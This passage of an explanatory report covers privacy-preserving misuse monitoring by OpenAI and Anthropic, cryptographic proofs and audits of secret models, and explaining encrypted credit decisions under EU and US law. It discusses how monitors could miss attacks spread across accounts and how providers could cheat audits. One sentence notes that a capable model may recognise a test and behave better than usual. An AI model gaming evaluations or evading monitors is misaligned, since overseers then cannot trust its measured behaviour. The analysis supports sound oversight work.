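| What reads the stored text | Classifiers, and reviewers if there is a flag | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company |
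| What an alert tells the developer | Which conversation to read | The type and severity of the problem | Details of the case, without prompts or answers |
| Who investigates | Approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| How a customer can contest an alert | The reviewer can check the text | By choosing to share text with OpenAI | By reporting its findings to Anthropic |
| Main source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Metz, Abdullahi |

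### What the provider would know about the 40 requests

With plain zero retention, the provider's classifiers would pass all 40 requests, and the provider would keep at most 40 low scores.

With 30-day retention, classifiers could compare all the requests from the past month. If the classifiers raised a flag, a reviewer could read the requests in order, work out which company the agent was attacking, and warn that company. Human review adds the most at this step because classifier scores don't include the victim's name.

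With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI might learn of a severe case of suspected cyber misuse on the engineering firm's account. It could suspend the account but could not identify the victim. The firm would get the full alert and could look up the requests in its own records. It would have good reason to act, because someone had stolen its login. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would produce a similar result. Anthropic would receive details of the case, and the firm would receive a list of flagged conversations. However, the alert would not come until the next scan, and the agent might finish the job before then.

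If the firm itself were the attacker, it would learn from the alert that the provider was suspicious, and from the list which requests had raised the suspicion. The provider could still suspend the account based on its own alert, but it would have to rely on the firm to say whether the alert was false.

The case with eight stolen accounts is the hardest to catch. If the accounts belong to eight different companies, the records sit in eight stores under eight sets of keys, and a scan of any one store finds only five weak clues. OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to catch misuse that involves several accounts, but neither company's announcement covers how the software would combine different customers' records. The provider could compare alerts from the eight stores, but five requests might not set off an alert in any of them. Anthropic did not have this problem on its own platform when it kept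 the text itself.

With an enclave alone, the provider would learn only what the approved code sent out. If that code checked one request at a time, the result would be the same as with zero retention. If OpenAI ran Private Safety Processing inside the enclave, it could receive the same signal as before, and its engineers also could not read the prompts during the run.

Even if customers hold the keys, a government that wanted the conversations could order the provider to change its software so that each alert included more text. US law already forces one exception to zero retention, and lawmakers could add others. OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its software flags for manual review. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that this exception appears in the footnote to OpenAI's announcement.

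### False alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 9 of the 10 attackers in the example and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the honest accounts. It would produce about 100 false alarms and 9 correct ones. Reviewers who can read the text could go through all 109 in a few days. But a provider that sees only the type and severity of each problem can either suspend every flagged account, though more than nine in ten are innocent, or wait for customers to investigate, which gives the attackers more time.

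OpenAI replies that customers can investigate alerts in their own systems and share relevant text if they want to appeal. The Indian Express objected in August that this did not explain how the company would handle false positives. Anthropic concedes that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. It says customers in regulated industries wanted their own staff to do this review because strict rules govern who may see legal or medical material.

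To appeal, a customer has to reveal the text it was trying to protect. A law firm might not be allowed to do that, even to save its account. A customer could also mislead the provider by sharing 35 harmless requests and leaving out the 5 worst. Numbering and signing every exchange would expose such gaps if the provider kept a count.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether 1 in 1,000 is optimistic. The closest published figures come from Google DeepMind and cover attacks spread over a single conversation. Attacks spread over several accounts and weeks are probably harder to catch. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish results on artificial attacks without revealing any customer's data, and those results would be the most useful thing for them to release next.

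### Customers who police themselves

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's own security team now has to handle the alerts. The large banks that helped Anthropic design the system already have such teams, which watch for employee misconduct. They know which engineer is testing the bank's defences, so they may judge a cybersecurity alert better than an outsider would. A start-up with ten employees may have no one to read the alerts.

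Some customers also have reasons to ignore misuse. A company might not want to record that a senior employee had misused the model, or might fear losing access if it reported a real case. Anthropic's own alert partly addresses this, because Anthropic can notice that a customer has closed 20 serious cases in a row as harmless, but it can't tell whether the customer was right. An outside reviewer with the necessary legal clearance could check a random sample of closed cases.

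Neither system covers people who use ChatGPT or Claude on a personal plan. Their data settings stay the same, and Anthropic already kept their conversations.

### Misuse that no one has seen before

A classifier looks for patterns its designers had in mind. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards scans for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and other serious misuse. Someone may invent a kind of misuse that fits none of these categories. An analyst who reads conversations can notice something strange without being able to classify it, but under these systems no analyst at the provider reads them.

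Anthropic has also promised not to use the stored data to train its models or classifiers. This protects privacy, but Anthropic will have to improve its classifiers using consumer accounts, artificial attacks and what customers choose to report. Threat reports like the one on the 50 organisations may become harder to write if attackers move to accounts whose text the company can't read.

Keeping encrypted records still has an advantage over zero retention. If Anthropic learns of a new method of attack, it could update the scanning software and search the past 30 days of requests for it.

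### Promises that customers cannot check

Customers mostly have to trust the companies' account of how the scanning software behaves. A cloud log can show when the software used the customer's key, but not what it did with the decrypted text. Alerts could also carry hidden information about a conversation. With 1,000 different alert codes, for example, each alert could carry about 10 bits. Ten bits can hold very little text, but they are enough to mark which customers had discussed a particular subject.

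The split between companies gives some protection. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, so to get the text out of the customer's account, Anthropic would need the cloud company's help or a hidden function that the cloud company failed to notice. But Anthropic's own service processes the prompts first, when the model answers them, and customers can't verify that the service deletes its temporary copies.

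Enclaves are the companies' best reply to this objection, because customers can use attestation to check which program is handling their text. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can give stronger guarantees than a policy and can support safety checks without routine human access to data. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Updates are especially difficult for misuse detection, because a provider has to change its classifiers quickly when attackers change their methods, and every change gives customers a new program to check.

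## Checking claims about a model that stays secret

Suppose a developer says that its secret model passed a safety test and that the same model now answers customers. Attestation can show which program an enclave is running, but many models don't run in enclaves, and an outsider without the weights has to take both claims on trust. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes by the provider that a customer can't reliably detect from the text of an answer, such as switching to a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers, dropping part of the conversation or changing the hidden instructions. Cryptography can expose some of these changes without revealing the weights.

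### Fixing the model in advance

A developer can commit to a secret model by running its weights through a hash function, like the one that measures an enclave's software, and publishing the result. After that, the developer can't swap in a different model and claim it is the original.

A plain hash can still reveal that a developer's secret model is a copy of a public one, because anyone can hash the public file and notice the match. To prevent this, the developer can add a long, secret random number to the file before hashing it. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the weights and the number so that anyone can recompute the hash.

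A developer ordered by a court to hand over the model it served in March could supply a safer version made in June. If the developer had committed to the March model, the court could check the file against the published value. The developer could still claim to have deleted the March model, and the court couldn't recover it from the commitment.

A commitment doesn't show which model produced a particular answer. An auditor with the weights could check by rerunning the prompt, but if the weights are secret, the auditor needs a proof.

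### Turning a model into equations

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given answer. To make the proof, the developer first writes the whole computation as equations, called constraints.

Suppose part of a model has two secret weights, 2 and 5, and receives the activations 3 and 4. It computes s = 2×3 + 5×4 = 26 and then replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. That second step, h = max(0, s), is equivalent to three conditions:

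h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, and h(h − s) = 0.

If s were −4, the correct h would be 0. A claimed value of 3 would satisfy the first two conditions but not the last, because 3 × 7 = 21. For functions such as exponentials, a developer can instead prove that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

A large model produces hundreds of billions of such numbers, far too many for a customer to check one by one. A method called sumcheck, which several recent systems use, reduces a long sum to a check at one random point. For the sum above, the weights become the line w(x) = 2 + 3x, which gives 2 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. The activations become a(x) = 3 + x. The check then works like this:

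1. The developer claims that the total is 26 and sends the product of the two lines, g(x) = 6 + 11x + 3x².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 10.
4. The developer reveals that w(10) = 32 and a(10) = 13, and proves that both values fit its commitments.
5. The verifier checks that 32 × 13 = 416, which is also g(10).

A developer who falsely claimed a total of 30 could send 8 + 11x + 3x², which passes step 2. But that formula gives 418 at x = 10, so it fails step 5. Two different quadratic formulas can agree at no more than two points, and real systems choose the random number from an enormous range. Each round halves the problem, so a list of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds. The developer can get the "random" numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, which turns the conversation into a file that anyone can check later.

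This version of the check is not yet zero-knowledge, because the value w(10) = 32 gives the verifier an equation about the two secret weights. A second proof with a different random number would let the verifier solve for both. Zero-knowledge systems mix in random numbers that hide these values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a fast system without this protection and estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights. The system therefore suits open-weight models, whose users want to know which model answered but don't need its weights to stay secret.

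The developer needs the weights, the prompt and all the activations in plaintext to produce a zero-knowledge proof. These proofs therefore keep the model secret from customers but don't hide customers' prompts from the developer. They require much less computation than homomorphic encryption because the model runs on plaintext.

### Proofs for large models

Until recently, proofs for language models took hours or days. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, so a 100-token answer would have taken about three days.

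On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick. This open-weight model from Meta has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor. The developer also needs 39 minutes to create a commitment, which covers about 16 million requests.

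That speed depends on proving 24 requests together. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on another checking method that shares the model's name, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single request. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary server needs to process the same text. It is still much faster than earlier systems. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that a system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve's rate works out at about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens.

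| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose system cited in *DiFR* | Llama-2-7B | 2,646 s per token | Yes |
| FlashProve (Help Net Security, *Maverick*) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 s per 1,024-token request in a batch, 58.8 s alone | Yes |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B | 398 s for 16,384 tokens | No |

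The systems differ in what they prove. By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the model's top choice after the 1,024-token window. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test, which a token can pass without being the top choice. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words, and would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random sampling and the stopping point. Its proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes, which an auditor could handle but few customers would want with every answer.

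Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol. The fast software that runs the protocol does not have the same guarantee, and Help Net Security reports that someone still has to compare the formal statements with the paper and the code by hand. FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture, and the time it takes to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

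### The model that the proof describes

FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of an integer version of the model. Ordinary services use floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. With rounding to the nearest whole number after every addition, (0.4 + 0.4) + 1 gives 2, but 0.4 + (0.4 + 1) gives 1. Tiny rounding differences can occasionally change a token, and the model then continues from a different text.

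Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's top choices, and none matched at every position. A failed match therefore doesn't show that a provider has cheated. A provider that wants strict proofs has to serve the integer model itself.

Serving the integer model also reduces quality. In Sable, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher. The loss was smaller on practical tests of two newer Qwen models, whose integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

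Song instead checks random parts of the floating-point computation, allowing for normal rounding. If a provider cheats on half of the computation, 20 random checks will miss it less than once in a million attempts. If it cheats on only 10%, they will miss it 12% of the time. Song's default settings accept cheating on just under half of the computation. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 checks instead of 315 and makes the proof 6.6 times as much work. The default limit is reasonable for catching a provider that replaces the whole model, but too loose for a regulator who cares about a few altered answers. The prototype is also much slower than FlashProve, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights. Song has not yet finished proving that this version keeps the weights secret.

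Checks can be much faster if they reveal a little of the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all of a run's activations, then reveals the activations and weights along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds. An older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model. But every check reveals some weights, so a developer of a secret model would have to limit how many checks it allowed.

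### Proofs about training

The same methods can prove a benchmark score. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed combining proofs of a secret model's answers into a certificate for a whole test in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. FlashProve's one-token proofs suit multiple-choice questions. At its batch speed, proving the answers to a 500-question test with 1,024 tokens per question would take about 78 minutes on one H100.

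Proving how a developer trained the model is much harder, because the proof has to cover every training step, including the backward pass and the weight update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and VGG-11 is far smaller than a modern language model.

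Liang and colleagues therefore prove something about the finished model instead:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts medical text.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test data.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the data and proves the result.

The order matters because a developer who knew the data could train the model on it before making the commitment. The auditor could use the method to compare the model's error rates for two groups of people, or to measure how well the model predicts one person's medical record. An unusually good prediction may mean that the model memorised the record.

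Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second for a text of 512 tokens. A complete proof would take longer because these times exclude some parts of the computation.

This kind of proof can show that a model predicts medical text well, but not that the developer trained it on licensed records or left out dangerous material. For now, an outsider would need the developer's records, or training inside an enclave, to check those claims about the training run.

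### A model and a test in a sealed room

An enclave can also produce a trustworthy score while keeping both the model and the test secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for when the developer won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its questions.

The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation and then send the enclave their encrypted secrets. The enclave runs the auditor's code on the model in a sandbox, a restricted area from which the code can't tamper with the rest of the system. It then releases a signed statement containing only the overall score and hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone can look up this statement in a public log.

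When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the log before it starts. Each answer comes with a statement linking it to the model and the score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to show that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed an audit.

They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three tests. These enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the team stored the model's weights at 4 bits each instead of 16. The table compares this setup with the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU.

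| | Compressed model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from not using a GPU, and the enclave roughly doubles the price. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a confidential GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Later measurements of NVIDIA's confidential mode suggest the true figure could be much lower.

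Using a compressed model in place of the full one is a more lasting problem, because some enclaves will always be too small for the largest models. The enclave can compress the model itself and sign a statement that the small model came from the large one, but this doesn't prove that the two behave alike. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, although a difference in how much text each version could handle may explain part of that. If the test had measured knowledge useful for building weapons, the signed score could have made the full model look safer than it was. The toxicity rates were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but they come from only 500 prompts, where that difference is a single reply.

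The score is also only as reliable as the chip. Someone who stole the chip's signing key could certify a test that never took place. If the parties repeated the audit on chips from several manufacturers, a forger would have to compromise all of them, but a flaw in any one chip could leak both the weights and the questions.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

In many audits of automated decisions, the auditor sends in test cases and the provider returns the model's decisions, without using proofs or enclaves. A provider that recognises the test cases can change its answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements they turned up.

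Very little cheating may be enough. Suppose a regulator compares a bank's approval rates for men and women and allows a gap of up to ε. If the true gap is d and the smaller group in the test has n people, the bank has to change at least

(d − ε) × n

decisions to pass. With 200 men and 200 women and a gap 0.01 above the limit, it needs to change only two.

An oblivious audit hides which cases the auditor is using. The regulator and the bank first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The bank records the model's decision on each one and commits to the list. The regulator then secretly picks some of the cases and uses private information retrieval to get only those decisions.

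Suppose the bank's decisions on four candidates are (1, 0, 1, 1), and the regulator wants the third. It encrypts the list (0, 0, 1, 0) with a key that only it holds and sends the result to the bank. The bank multiplies the two lists slot by slot and adds the products, all under encryption, which gives an encrypted 1. The bank treats every decision the same way and can't decrypt the list, so the encryption hides the regulator's choice from the company it is inspecting.

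This is fast because the model runs on plaintext, and only the retrieval uses encryption. After some preparation, each retrieval takes about 1 millisecond from a 128-kilobyte list and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. The smaller list can hold about a million yes-or-no decisions at one bit each.

The regulator also includes some check questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the bank has changed one of those answers, the regulator catches it. Godinot and colleagues calculated how often a regulator would catch a provider that tried to hide half of its unfairness, using data on credit card defaults, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and social media posts (HateDay). In their calculation, the regulator has 50 check questions and retrieves half of the candidates' decisions.

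| Data and groups compared | Decisions changed, ordinary audit | Decisions changed, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is useful but depends on how cautious the provider is. The figures for the oblivious audit assume that the provider removes the whole gap among the candidates, so that it will pass whichever ones the regulator picks. In the credit card example, the provider could instead make only about 75 changes, just enough to bring the gap among all the candidates down to the limit. The check questions would then catch it about 20% of the time, as in an ordinary audit. But it would still fail about half the time, because random variation would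 push the gap in the regulator's sample over the limit.

A provider can also behave fairly towards every agreed candidate and unfairly towards everyone else. To prevent this, the regulator could hide its questions completely by encrypting them and having the provider run the model on the ciphertexts. This might already be practical for a small credit model, but not for a large language model. Alternatively, the provider could prove that each recorded decision came from the committed model that it uses for customers. It then couldn't change individual answers, even if it knew all the questions.

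### Proved scores and real behaviour

A valid proof of a score shows only how one model answered one set of questions. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to 1 in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. A test of 500 such requests has a 61% chance of finding no dangerous reply, and the developer could then publish a valid proof of a perfect score.

A larger sample would help detect rare failures, but it would not fix a badly chosen test. A model might refuse every dangerous request in English but answer the same requests in another language. A bank's model might approve men and women equally often but reject people from certain neighbourhoods. A correct proof that the model passed the English test or the gender test would not reveal these problems.

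Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026) that a model can pass some published certification schemes and still lack the certified property in ordinary use. They recommend using fresh test data for each audit, independent of both the model and its training data. Public benchmarks fail this requirement because the developer can see the questions before it commits to a model.

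New test questions are expensive, especially if experts have to write them. The developer sees the questions when it runs the model to produce a zero-knowledge proof, but an enclave can keep them hidden from the developer, which makes them safer to reuse. The auditor would still have to limit the number of tests, because a developer who could try many versions of a model would learn something from each score.

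A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. A proof would accurately record that behaviour. Hiding the auditor's identity from the company wouldn't solve this, because the model may recognise a test from the questions themselves.

The same weights can behave differently with different hidden instructions, search tools or safety filters, so an auditor should also ask for a commitment to these parts of the service. For this reason, Song includes hidden instructions and the rules for choosing tokens in the commitment.

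### Inspectors inside the company

People can look for problems that no one has yet turned into a test. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees' access. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

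In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

On those terms, Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives evaluators more freedom to investigate, while OpenAI's gives access to more organisations. Under both arrangements, the company decides who gets access, and the public can't see what it has removed from a report. Delaying a report could also matter a great deal if it covered a model the company was about to release.

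Unlike a proof, embedded evaluators can follow up on something odd, ask an engineer why a test looks different from the last one, and notice that the company never ran an obvious experiment. But outsiders have to trust the evaluators' judgement and honesty, whereas anyone with the right software can check a proof.

| Question | How an outsider could get an answer | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
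| Did the committed model produce this answer? | A zero-knowledge proof of inference | Whether the model is safe |
| Did it really get this score? | A proof covering the whole test, or an attestable audit | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| Did the provider treat the auditor's cases specially? | An oblivious audit with check questions | How it treats people outside the agreed set |
| What has nobody thought to test? | Embedded evaluators | What the evaluators missed or could not publish |
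| Does the public service use the model that the evaluators studied? | A commitment that the evaluators check, plus proofs for later answers | Whether the evaluators saw everything relevant |

Inspection and proofs complement each other. Evaluators inside the company could study a model, confirm that the published commitment matches it, and choose the tests. Customers could then use proofs to check that the company was still serving that model. Infobae lists this among Anthropic's suggested uses for FlashProve, but Ticong reports that Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

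Evaluators could also publish cryptographic commitments to their own reports. If METR did this for each full report before Anthropic redacted it, a court that later obtained the original could check that no one had altered it and see exactly what the company had removed. The commitment would need to include a secret random number, because otherwise someone could guess a short redacted passage, hash the completed report and check whether the hash matched the commitment.

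## Explaining and contesting decisions made by an encrypted model

A lender can prove that the model it committed to refused a loan, but the applicant will mostly want to know why, and what would change the decision. Encryption affects who can find those answers.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores each applicant with the rule

score = 0.4 × income − 0.6 × debt + 0.1.

Income and debt both run from 0 to 1, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below zero. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and debt of 0.9 scores 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.24. Each unit of debt lowers her score by 0.6, so her debt would have to fall by 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4, to 0.5, to bring her score to zero. A higher income alone would not be enough, because it would have to rise to 1.1, above the maximum of 1. If the lender tells her that a debt of 0.5 would have reversed the decision, it gives her what researchers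 call a counterfactual explanation.

To find the counterfactual, someone needs either the rule or the ability to run it on altered figures, even if it returns only yes or no. An adviser could try debts of 0.45 (approved), 0.675 (refused), 0.5625 (refused) and 0.50625 (refused), which would show that the limit lies between 0.45 and about 0.506. Ten tries would locate it to within 0.001.

Now suppose one key encrypts the rule, the applicant's figures and her score. If the lender holds the key, it can decrypt all three and do the sum above, so encryption leaves the applicant no worse off.

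If the applicant holds the key, she can read her score, but she could also decrypt the rule, which few lenders would allow. The lender could instead leave the rule in plaintext on its own server and encrypt only her figures. She could then ask the server to score a debt of 0.5 and see that it is enough. But the lender could not read its own decision and would have to take her word that she scored −0.24 and not 0.24, unless she proved that she had decrypted the result correctly.

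A quorum might consist of the lender, a regulator and a consumer group, any two of which can decrypt. The server could compute on ciphertexts how far an applicant's debt would have to fall for approval, and the quorum could release only that number, 0.4, while keeping the rule secret. Two of the three would have to decrypt the result for every applicant who asked.

If only an enclave has the key, the approved program must produce any explanation the applicant gets. A program that outputs "refused" and erases everything else leaves no record of how it reached the decision. The applicant could enter her figures again and a new program could rerun the rule, but only if someone had kept the version used in her case.

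Answering such questions also gives away the rule. If the lender returned exact scores, three questions would reveal all of it. An applicant with no income or debt scores 0.1, one with an income of 1 and no debt scores 0.5, and one with a debt of 1 and no income scores −0.5. Even with yes-or-no answers, two points on the borderline, such as (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.3), are enough to draw the line between approval and refusal. Lenders therefore have a commercial reason to refuse explanations, which European courts have already had to consider.

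### The GDPR and two credit agencies

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A lender can still automate refusals if this is necessary for a contract, if a law allows it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, and she can give her side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

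Many lenders buy scores from an outside agency. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court (the CJEU), concerns someone whom a lender refused after a negative report from the German agency SCHUFA. The court held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on its score (A&O Shearman). This holding depended on the facts of the case, in which, according to the German court, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

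The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Encryption can create a similar gap, because the developer may have only the rule and the lender only the applicant's figures. In SCHUFA's case, the court could close the gap by placing the duty to explain on the company that had the information, but with an encrypted model there may be no such company.

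The second case began when a phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog, explains that the company refused her because she had failed an automated check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, and she wanted to know how she could have failed.

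In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data. The explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch notes that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A file of decrypted weights would not give her an explanation of this kind, such as "You would have passed with a debt of 0.5."

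The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret, but datenschutz-notizen reports that this provision conflicts with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

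This procedure works well when a quorum can decrypt the rule, because its members could re-encrypt it so that only the court could read it. It works badly if no one can decrypt the rule, because the judge would have nothing to weigh.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For credit scoring, they now start on December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether moving an existing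 model into an enclave would count as a significant change, since its scores would stay the same.

The European Commission publishes the amended Act article by article. Three of the postponed duties matter most here:

- Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks.
- Under *Article 26*, the deployer, here the lender, must keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The lender must also tell applicants that it is using the system.
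- Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it.

*Article 86* gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The lender has to provide it, even if another company built the system. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, and a statement like "The system scored you below zero" would not do that.

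Article 86 of the Act should have applied since August 2, 2026, because lawmakers did not postpone it. But they did postpone the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

Regulators get more access than applicants. *Article 74* gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to its training and test data. For banks, the regulator is normally the national financial supervisor. A regulator can also demand source code, but only if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have failed or proved insufficient. The loan system's code would show that it multiplies by two numbers, adds a third and refuses the loan if the result is below zero, but not that the numbers are 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1. Annex VII of the Act lists "trained models" and their parameters separately among the things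 certification bodies may see, which suggests that source code does not include weights.

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If an AI company sold a credit scorer built this way to a bank, the AI Office would apparently supervise the company, and the financial regulator would supervise the bank. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office order access to a system, demand explanations and require a company to keep its records. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses.

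Under Article 75, as published by Mishcon de Reya, a national regulator that can't get information about an underlying model may ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. From December 2027, a company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must also agree in writing what technical access it will give, and regulators will be able to fine it if it doesn't. Suppliers that deliver sealed weights will have to plan for this requirement.

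### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B does not allow a lender to say only that she failed to reach the required score.

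The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. If those people have an average income of 0.6 and an average debt of 0.5, the refused applicant lost 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 points on income and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on debt, so debt is the main reason.

Encryption complicates this method because the lender needs an average over other applicants. If every applicant held her own key, the lender could not calculate that average from their records. The commentary allows other methods that give similar results, so the lender could perhaps use artificial applicants instead.

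The reason an American lender gives is less useful than the European counterfactual, because the lender can write "excessive obligations in relation to income" without saying how much debt would be acceptable. If the lender used a score from a credit agency, however, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to the score and the main factors that lowered it.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for an adverse credit decision. The Bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance on other subjects and may not enforce this view strictly. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for encryption.

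### "We cannot decrypt it"

No court appears to have ruled on a lender's claim that it can't explain a decision because it doesn't hold the key. The table gives the most likely answers.

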